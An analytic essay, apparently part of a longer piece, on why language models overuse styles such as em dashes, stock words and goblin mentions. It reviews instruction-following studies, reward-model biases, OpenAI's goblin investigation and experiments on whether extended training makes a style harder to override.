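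Models eventually follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. When researchers asked 20 models to include up to 500 specified words in a report, even the best model included only 68% of them when given all 500. The order of the rules can matter in much shorter lists. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of instructions about code, models that wrote the code in one turn followed the first instruction best. Freeburg's ban on em dashes came last in its list, which may have reduced compliance with it.

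Two instructions can also conflict. A user might forbid em dashes but ask the model to match a sample full of them, or a company's hidden system prompt might ask for a dramatic style. It is hard to predict which instruction the model will follow. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models don't reliably give system prompts priority over users, and that they respond more to signs of authority or expertise. One can test for a conflict by sending only the ban and a plain request through a developer interface that adds no system prompt. If the dashes disappear, adding the other instructions back one at a time should reveal which one is responsible.

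### Can a ban make the em dash more likely?

Banning a word might make a language model more likely to use it, because the ban puts the word in the prompt. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear often think of one. Whether the ban has this effect depends on the baseline, and the obvious baseline is the same prompt without the ban.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B was much more likely to use a banned word when it had a strong default tendency to use that word. Each of 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and a second version told the model not to use that word. Rana had another model screen the prompts for ambiguity without seeing the expected answer. The banned word appeared in 5% of answers when its default chance of appearing was below 20%, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%.

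Naming the banned word sometimes made it more likely. This happened in 27.2% of the prompts where the model's preferred answer broke the ban (about 170 failures) and in 12.8% of those where it did not (about 240 successes). Overall, this happened in roughly one prompt in six, and in most of those the model still avoided the word. In 40% of the failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough to prevent the failure.

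When Rana's results are weighted by the number of prompts, banning words that were already unlikely had almost no effect on average, because a few large increases canceled out many small decreases. Banning a style that a model hardly uses may therefore be pointless or slightly harmful. But the experiment covered one small model, and its questions left little room to comply, since there is no good one-word substitute for "Paris". A writer can nearly always replace an em dash with a comma, a colon or a full stop.

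The study also shows why a sign of priming has to be checked in successes as well as failures. Attention weight measures how much the model draws on each earlier token. The model gave more of it to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not a good explanation for the failures.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more general rebound. Its dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts, each with a "do not mention" instruction followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. In most of the nine open models tested, the forbidden word was more likely at the end of the prompt when the filler was short than when it was long.

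However, Mann and colleagues measured this rebound against the same ban followed by the longest filler, not against a prompt without the word. The result therefore shows that a word is more likely soon after it is mentioned than much later, which would probably also be true if the prompt had praised it. The models ranged in size from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and several had not been trained to follow instructions, so for those models the ban was just more text containing the word. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse. Mann and colleagues also measured only probabilities, so their results don't show how often the models would have written the forbidden words.

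In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For example, they asked for a description of the Arctic and either required a white bear, forbade mentioning one, or said nothing about bears. They trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's internal activity. The concept was generally easiest to detect when the prompt required it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and far harder when the prompt left it out. The same pattern held even when the ban described the animal without naming it.

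A full white bear effect would have made the forbidden concept easier to detect than the requested one. The result is less surprising, since a model may need to represent a concept to avoid it. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether representing the forbidden concept helps or hinders compliance. In the answers, the concept appeared 10% of the time when the prompt didn't mention it and never when the prompt forbade it. The zero may be an artifact, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that broke the ban from their analyses of suppression.

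None of these experiments involved punctuation, and none is a reason to avoid "do not" instructions in general. Freeburg's second study is more relevant to em dashes, since adding a ban on them cut GPT-4.1's rate by more than half. If naming the em dash encouraged some dashes, the ban prevented many more. The rate might still have fallen further with an instruction that didn't name them, such as one that lists the punctuation marks the model may use. An experimenter could compare both wordings with a prompt that has no rule. The ban would be counterproductive only if it produced more dashes than the prompt with no rule.

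### Diagnosing one em dash failure

Suppose a user writes "Do not use em dashes" and gets an essay with six of them. The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most laborious.

1. Run the same prompt ten times in new conversations, and ten more times without the ban. If the ban nearly eliminates em dashes, the original essay was a lapse.
2. State the rule in three other ways, including one that says exactly which marks it covers. If the dashes disappear, the first wording was the problem.
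3. Give the model the recognition test. If it can't tell which passages break the rule, it doesn't know the rule.
4. Ask the model to replace every em dash in a finished essay. If it can't, it lacks the ability.
5. Ask for a single paragraph, with the ban as the last line of the prompt. If the dashes disappear, suspect the length of the text or conversation.
6. Remove every other instruction, including saved preferences and the system prompt. If the dashes disappear, put the instructions back one at a time to find the conflict.
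7. Replace the ban with a list of permitted punctuation marks. If this works and the ban produced more dashes than no rule at all, naming the em dash was the cause.
8. Forbid another punctuation mark that the model uses about as often. If that mark survives just as well, the model is generally poor at obeying such bans. If the em dash survives much better, habit is still a possible explanation, and the next step is to look for its source in training.

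## Finding what in training rewarded the style

If a style survives a ban better than other equally common styles, something in training may have rewarded it. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers keep their training data and reward models secret. The most complete public account comes from OpenAI, which explained in April 2026 why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

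OpenAI first saw the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time. It did not give the underlying rates.

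Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of them came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

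A playful system prompt could explain some of this without training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, the difference can't be due to goblins appearing mostly in high-scoring tasks. The answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, but the model would still have learned to mention goblins.

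OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

The goblins also spread through recycled text. Developers often use answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a later model can learn a tic by imitation. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

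OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes this line, which told the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

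This explanation is convincing, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI did not report training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. It also removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time, so if later models mention fewer goblins, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible.

### Did the goblins become a habit?

OpenAI calls the model's goblin mentions a habit in the everyday sense. In neuroscience, a habit depends on its cue, so a habit tied to the Nerdy prompt should have grown mainly under that prompt. The model earned the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but it also came to mention goblins in ordinary conversations without it.

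Ordinary generalization explains the spread better. The same weights produce the answers for every personality, and nothing in reinforcement learning limits a change to the prompts that earned the reward. For example, if the model mentioned goblins in one answer in 100 with the Nerdy prompt and one in 10,000 without it, and training multiplied the odds by five everywhere, the rates would become about one in 20 and one in 2,000. Both would have grown by about the same proportion, as OpenAI observed.

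Reusing a model's answers as fine-tuning data is more like habit, at least in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory, where repeating an action strengthens it whether or not it brings a reward. When a model writes about goblins and its answers become training examples, it becomes more likely to mention goblins again, even though nobody wants it to. But supervised fine-tuning is meant to make a model imitate its examples, so any phrase common in them would spread the same way.

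GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI discovered the problem, so the increase in that model does not show that the goblin references no longer depended on reward.

Only the line in Codex's instructions comes close to a test for habit, because OpenAI used it to tell the model that the creatures were unwanted. OpenAI did not report how often the creatures appeared with and without the line, but it published a command that starts Codex with the line removed. A user could run the same tasks both ways and measure how often the creatures still appear despite the instruction.

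### How a reward strengthens a default

The rule given earlier for bulleted lists is a special case of a more general formula, which likewise holds at the optimum:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(k × reward) / Z.

Here k is 1/β, so it is large when the penalty for drift is weak. Z is the sum of old probability × e^(k × reward) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

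Suppose a tic appears in 10% of a model's answers, and answers with the tic earn a slightly higher reward, so that k times the difference is 2. If answers without the tic have a reward of zero, the numerators are 0.10 × e^2, or about 0.74, for answers with the tic and 0.90 for the rest. Their sum, Z, is 1.64, so the tic now appears in 0.74/1.64, or about 45%, of answers.

Suppose that forbidding the tic lowers its log-odds by 3 in both models, which divides the odds by about 20. The tic's share would fall from 10% to 0.6% in the starting model and from 45% to 3.9% in the tuned model. The tuned model would violate the instruction about seven times as often, even though it is just as sensitive to the instruction as the starting model. Finding a reward for a style therefore explains why the style is common, but is not evidence of a habit.

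The formula also implies that reward can only amplify what a model already does. If the starting model never produces a style, the style's old probability is zero, and no reward can raise it.

### Lists, length and tone

The reward in the example need not be large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly reward models favor five stylistic features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, it used 100 questions. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two answers compared were therefore both rewrites, and they differed mainly in that feature.

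Bharadwaj and colleagues gave these pairs to four reward models and to three general-purpose models acting as judges. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of pairs.

People also tended to prefer the lists. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score lists higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, so it would rank the list first every time if the two answers were otherwise equal. Turning votes into scores can thus make a moderate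 preference look unanimous without any error by the reward model. A gap of 0.64 would also be enough to produce the rise from 10% to 45% in the example above if β were about 0.32.

Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases of error, since the reward models and people chose different answers in more than half of the pairs. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with being chosen by the reward models and −0.12 with being chosen by people on the same pairs. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical answers tend to have other merits. A reward model trained on such data can't separate the effect of the jargon from that of the other merits.

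To test whether the bias came from the training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The average difference between how often the models and people preferred that feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This supports the view that the reward models learned much of their bias from their original training comparisons, although the extra training slightly worsened their agreement with people on lists and flattery.

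Some newer reward models favor short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. The oldest model did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

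Fein and colleagues also found a bias toward confident answers. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at picking it dropped by 22.6% on average. All five also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. A language model trained against such scores would learn to sound confident, whatever the raters had intended. Some reward models' scores also depended on how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing, and the simple correction that reduced the length bias did not work on this one.

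### Familiar phrasing

Raters may also favor a style merely because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They used a public dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. From it they formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and fitted the formula

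reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under a base model).

If α is positive, raters give higher marks to more predictable text, even when it is no more correct. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's. The answers were matched for correctness, but they could still differ in other ways. More predictable text may be clearer, for example, and clarity is a good reason to call an answer helpful.

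Putting this reward into the formula for tuned models raises the old probability to a power:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness/β).

Suppose a base model has two equally useful ways to start a sentence and uses them 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and the more common opening rises to about 94%. A stock phrase can therefore become dominant even if no rater particularly prefers it. The numbers are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, not from whole answers.

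*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more ratings would not remove this bias. It also reports that some models produce more varied text than the writing they are meant to match, so narrowing is not inevitable. Typicality can't explain the goblins, because raising probabilities to a power makes unusual wording rarer.

### Individual words

The evidence that raters are responsible for overused words is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote the rest. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb about 29 times as often as the base model, and "nuanced" about 84 times as often, though the second ratio is unreliable because the base model used "nuanced" only once or twice in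 2.3 million words. Overall, the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors had.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text with more of the overused words. They had the tuned model write thousands of abstracts and selected 30 pairs. The two abstracts in a pair covered the same study at about the same length, but one contained many more of the overused words. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants there, 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless and hurried participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4% of those ratings.

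They report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its estimate was again 52.4%, but they tested whether this differed from zero instead of from 50%, which would be an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

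Even if the preference is real, it is too small to explain the largest increases by itself. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds by about 2.6, far less than the factor of 29 for "underscore". The 52.4% also reflects the combined effect of many words.

Raters chose abstracts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, possibly because they had by then learned to associate the word with AI. Juzek and Ward had seen a similar reaction to "delve" among the 201 participants they recruited from India for *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). An experiment today may therefore be unable to reproduce the preferences of the people whose ratings shaped earlier models.

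### Searching open training data for Elias

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search it directly for the source of a style. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by prompting four models to write one. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and about half featured a lighthouse. One of the models was from the OLMo family, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data.

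"Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories but only 2.7 times in contemporary novels, and it was about as rare in the pretraining data. It was more common in the stories that the institute used to train OLMo 3 after pretraining, at 52.7 times per million words. Of those 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the direct preference optimization data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

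The rising share suggests that preference tuning may be responsible, but where the data consisted of pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the winning story. If the losing stories had just as many, the comparisons did not reward writing more of them. Counting lighthouses in both would show whether they did, much as OpenAI compared answers with and without goblins.

Hamilton and Mimno found the documents that contain the words, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes their work as tracing the pattern to its source documents. But Hamilton and Mimno conclude that so few stories can't explain the models' output by frequency alone. They speculate, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

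### Does the style predate preference tuning?

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), Mahapatra argues that models' stylistic habits don't come from preference tuning. He counted 24 features, from markdown headers to the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 answers from each of 13 models. He divided each feature's rate by its rate in large collections of human writing, then averaged these ratios for each model. The study included four base models and their tuned versions.

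| Model | Average ratio to human text, base version | Tuned version | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not make the style worse because none of the differences is statistically significant, but a high p-value means only that chance could have produced the difference, which doesn't rule out a real effect. The average is also very noisy because a few features that are rare in human text dominate it. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human texts did, and headers alone account for more than four-fifths of its score. Comparing each feature before and after tuning, on a logarithmic scale,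 would be more informative.

The study does provide good evidence that base models can have a marked style of their own. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human texts, more than any other model in the comparison. Mahapatra attributes such differences partly to the prompts, which all asked for formal discussions of topics such as remote work. Formal writing contains more headers and stock phrases than the average web page, so even a model that had learned human style perfectly would look abnormal compared with a mixture of all kinds of text. He also suggests that structure in a text makes more structure likely, so a text with two headers is likely to get a third. He acknowledges that he has tested neither mechanism. Another possibility is that the pretraining data already included text written by chatbots. Human essays on the same topics would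 make a better baseline.

Other comparisons show that tuning does change some features. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that models gave longer explanations for their answers after tuning, in every model and on every benchmark tested. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers while direct preference optimization reduced it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark got answers that all meant the same thing. Whether tuning increases or reduces a feature depends on the feature and the developer. For example, tuning removed the few em dashes that the base Llama 3.1 8B used.

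Freeburg argues that pretraining gives models the tendency to use em dashes and that later training determines how strong it becomes. This fits the formula, in which reward multiplies an existing probability. It would also reconcile much of the conflicting evidence, because a style can be present in the base model even if tuning accounts for most of its frequency.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show which stage of tuning introduced the style, because the tuned version has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the more likely source of the overused words, but the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are a reason not to assume this. To separate the stages, a researcher could count how often the style appears in the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference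 tuning, using the same prompts each time. The researcher could then search the example answers if the style jumps after supervised fine-tuning, or compare the preferred and rejected answers if it jumps after preference tuning. Repeating each count with an instruction that forbids the style would show whether the instruction had become less effective.

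## Testing whether more training makes the style harder to override

Finding the reward behind a style does not show whether the reward produced a habit or only a strong default. The best way to tell is to train the same model for longer and measure how much an instruction banning the style lowers its odds. More training makes a strong default more common, but the ban still lowers its odds by the same factor. If the style is a habit, the ban lowers its odds by a smaller factor as training continues.

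The table shows the difference with invented numbers for the share of suitable places in a text where the model puts an em dash.

| Training | By default | With a ban, if the style is a strong default | With a ban, if it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 20% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Long | 50% | 4.8% | 25% |

The ban always divides the odds of a violation by 20 for the strong default, but for the habit it divides them by 20, then 8, then 3 as training continues. Violations become more common in both cases, so the test should track steerability, which is how much the ban changes the odds.

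Overtraining experiments have mostly failed to produce habits in people, but they are easier to run on models. A researcher can train identical copies of a model for different lengths of time, or save copies of the weights (checkpoints) at successive points in training.

### Training models toward one side of a disagreement

The closest experiment concerns cultural values, so applying it to style is an inference. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite sides of one of six cultural divides. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. The other divides include individualism versus collectivism and indulgence versus restraint.

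For each divide, they trained one copy of each model toward each side, for twelve runs per model. They used 1,417 questions for training and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with supervised fine-tuning, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF.

At each checkpoint, Dierking and colleagues measured the default as the share of test questions on which the model preferred the trained side's answer under a neutral prompt. To measure steerability, they described one side as a principle and ordered the model to follow it without exception. A question counted only if the model preferred the requested answer whichever side was requested. To measure recognition, they gave the model the same description and asked which answer matched it, regardless of its own preference. The model again had to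 be right for both sides. A model that chose at random would score 25% on either measure, and one that always chose the trained answer would score zero.

Before supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 88% on steerability and 76% on recognition. After 48 updates, steerability had fallen to 27%. By the end of training, after 1,300 to 1,500 updates, steerability was 0.9%, recognition was 11%, and the model preferred the trained side by default on almost every question. All twelve runs showed this pattern.

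The other training methods had similar effects, depending on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Again, k is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a larger k allows more drift. With DPO, the default shifted almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at k = 0.5 and fell below 25% at k = 20. With RLHF, 52% of default answers fell on the trained side at k = 5 and 92% at k = 1,000. Steerability declined during training at every setting, and it declined faster when k was larger.

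Some of these scores are based on weak evidence. Dierking and colleagues trained the open models on whole-sentence answers but tested them on the letters A and B, and three of the twelve final Llama models gave almost no probability to either letter. Six others put at least 80% of their probability on the letters, and their steerability was no higher than 0.9%, so the collapse is real. But the researchers ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

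### Did the instruction lose its effect?

A strong default could produce the same collapse, because the steerability score depends only on which answer is more likely. Suppose an instruction always divides the odds of the trained answer by 100. At an early checkpoint, the model favors that answer by 20 to one, and the instruction reduces this to one to five, so the model complies. At a later checkpoint, the model favors the answer by 2,000 to one, and the instruction reduces this only to 20 to one, so it does not comply. The default score is 100% at both checkpoints and steerability falls from 100% to zero, even though the instruction changes the odds by the same factor. The DPO results have the same problem. Dierking and colleagues computed the answers' probabilities to produce their scores, so they could use those probabilities to check how the instruction's effect on the odds changed.

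Llama 3.1 had a clear initial preference on five of the six divides, and on those it lost steerability faster when training opposed that preference. This fits poorly with the explanation that training makes a default too strong for the instruction to override. The trained answer started out less likely in those runs, so it should have taken longer to become that strong. However, reversing a preference may require larger changes to the weights, which could do more damage.

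The free-form answers are more informative. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options, asked the Llama models to explain their view in a few sentences, and had another model rate each answer from 1 to 7. In the table, 7 is the trained side and 1 is the opposite side. The fourth column shows how far the instruction moved the answers, as a fraction of the farthest it could have moved them.

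| Updates | Neutral prompt | Told to take the opposite side | Share of possible distance | Multiple-choice steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.72 | 76% | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 2.06 | 77% | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 3.11 | 59% | 0.7% |
| End of training | 6.09 | 2.88 | 63% | 0.9% |

Most of the shift in the default happened in the first 48 updates, but by this measure the instruction's effect weakened only with further training. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-form obedience similarly stayed high for most of training and fell at the last two checkpoints. A habit would be expected to produce this kind of delay, but a seven-point scale is a crude substitute for log-odds. Measured in points, the instruction moved the answers further at the end of training (3.21) than before it (2.28).

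The models' behavior also resembled a habit in that it depended on the question format. Training used only multiple-choice questions, and at update 1,314 the models chose the trained answer to almost all of them whatever the instruction. When they answered in their own words, the same models still leaned toward the side they were told to take. The familiar format may have acted as a cue, but a familiar topic did not, since steerability was about 1% even on questions about work and family, which the models had never trained on.

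The RLHF runs suggest that general damage from long training, rather than a habit, may explain the loss of obedience. After 48 updates, free-form obedience was close to its original level of 6.28 (where 7 now means full obedience) at every setting of k. By the end of training, it had fallen to 4.31 at k = 10 but only to 5.38 at k = 1,000. At k = 10, the default had hardly moved toward the trained side, and the judge rejected 31% of the model's free-form answers as malformed. A habit can't explain the loss of obedience there, because the trained response never became dominant.

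### Why recognition failed too

The results do not fully fit either explanation that Schulz and Scheuber's experiment would compare, excess habit or weak goal-directed control. The model resisted instructions more as training increased, as excess habit predicts. But excess habit should leave the model's knowledge intact, and the model's ability to recognize which answer an instruction called for declined almost in step with its steerability. On most of the questions where an instruction failed, the model also failed to recognize the answer it called for.

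Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models further on recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still preferred the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Free-form obedience rose to 6.63, slightly above its level before any training. Some of the repaired models worked poorly, including one whose free-form answers were mostly malformed. In another, the default preference fell to 35%. Still, the further training could evidently restore obedience without undoing most of the default preference. They caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have directly improved the other.

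The recognition score also probably reflects more than knowledge. In the test, the model chooses between one answer from each side, as in training, so a strong tendency to pick the trained side's answer would lower the score even if the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. The final score of 11% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often gave the same answer whichever side the prompt described.

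A smaller experiment by Dierking and colleagues adds to this doubt. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning with Pew Research Center survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training, the model followed both instructions on 46% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so passing the test can't be necessary for following an instruction. After training, it followed both instructions on only 31% of questions but passed the recognition test on 33%. A yes-or-no test on single passages, like the earlier one for em dashes, should measure recognition more cleanly because the trained response is not one of the possible answers.

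Instructions about style also tend to be easier to apply than instructions about values. To answer as a collectivist, a model must work out what collectivism implies for the question, while a ban on em dashes names a single character. Training probably wouldn't make a model unable to recognize that character. Dierking and colleagues also trained only on one-sided questions, whereas developers usually combine training on style preferences with training on following instructions.

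### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Ordinary instruction tuning can also make a model less responsive to its prompt if it continues long enough. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on general collections of instructions and example answers. During training, they tested the models on prompts that contradicted what the models had memorized. For example, a model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the phrase ended in "heavy" rather than the memorized "fonder".

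On these altered quotations, Llama 2 7B's score for following the instruction rose from 40% to 70%, then declined. On questions about passages describing fictional world events, its score rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling. The same rise and fall occurred across all three models and three training collections. The models' scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began, so general damage is an unlikely cause. Telling the models to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

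This happens because different examples have the most influence on learning at different points in training. An example changes the weights roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to the right answer. Suppose one example asks for the top scorers in a table the model has never seen, and another gives a biography of Lionel Messi and asks which country he plays for. Early in training, p might be 0.1 for the table example and 0.7 for the Messi example, so the table example has three times the influence (0.9 against 0.3) and the model learns to read the context. Later, p might be 0.98 for the table example and 0.9 for the Messi example, so the Messi example has five times the influence (0.1 against 0.02), and the model can improve on it by relying more on memory.

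Goyal and colleagues tested this by removing the quarter of the examples that the model could most easily answer without the context, and the decline almost disappeared. Adding examples that contradicted memorized facts helped on similar factual questions but not on the altered quotations, which are closer to instructions about style.

Something similar could happen with style. If a user asks for a bulleted shopping list and the model would have written one anyway, it can satisfy the request even if it ignores the word "bulleted". A model trained on many such examples might first learn to follow style instructions and later rely more on its defaults. The mixture of examples would be the cause, though the result would look like overtraining, and repeating a better mixture might do no harm.

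The chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's message, might also cue the trained style. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models became worse at using information from the prompt when the prompt was in this template.

This failure is not inevitable, and newer models show less of it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a single passage contradicted what the models knew, four of five followed the passage 94% to 100% of the time, and how certain they had been of the original fact made little difference. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that training on examples with supporting context made models depend more on what the prompt provided. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026),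 DPO with the same goal raised a model's rate of following the context from 47% to 76%.

### The missing experiment on style

No published study appears to have varied the amount of preference tuning and then measured how well the model followed instructions about style. The closest studies each lack one part of this design.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, measured how often models at different stages of training produce, by default, the Mandarin counterpart of "It isn't a tool. It's a partner." They did not test whether instructions change that rate. Across five families of open models, the construction was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than before. In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, it was more frequent still after DPO. The preferred answers in those two families' training data also contained it 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones.

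*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models followed instructions but did not vary the amount of training. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same math problems with matched budgets, then measured how consistently each copy played a character described in its prompt. The original model scored 3.19. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered the score slightly, to 3.06, and supervised fine-tuning on example solutions lowered it to 2.53. When the reinforcement learning included prompts with assigned characters, the score rose to 3.41. Since the budgets were matched, the content of the training evidently mattered.

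Comparisons between released checkpoints disagree on whether more training makes models harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models significantly harder to steer with prompts in 35 of 76 comparisons and easier in seven. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered OLMo 3 by changing its internal activity instead of giving it instructions, and found that this worked less well after DPO but better again after training on reasoning. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) found that when a user mentioned both a practical constraint and distress, OLMo 2 7B gave advice that missed the user's goal in 52% of cases both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but in only 14% after DPO. More preference tuning can therefore make a model more attentive to what a user wants.

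### How to run it

A researcher could start with an open model that has finished supervised fine-tuning and occasionally uses em dashes. They would write pairs of answers that differ only in that one has em dashes where the other has commas or colons, then train copies of the model on these pairs with DPO. Peng and colleagues recommend a similar design for the construction they study, with the same starting model, sources, prompts and number of updates in every condition, and several runs of each.

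In the first set of copies, the version with em dashes would always win. In the second, the version with parentheses, the control style, would always win. In the third, a coin flip would decide the winner, so these copies would get as much training but no consistent preference. The researcher would save checkpoints at doubling intervals, for example after 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 6,400 updates. Each checkpoint would write essays under three separate prompts, one neutral, one banning em dashes and one banning parentheses, with each essay written in a new conversation.

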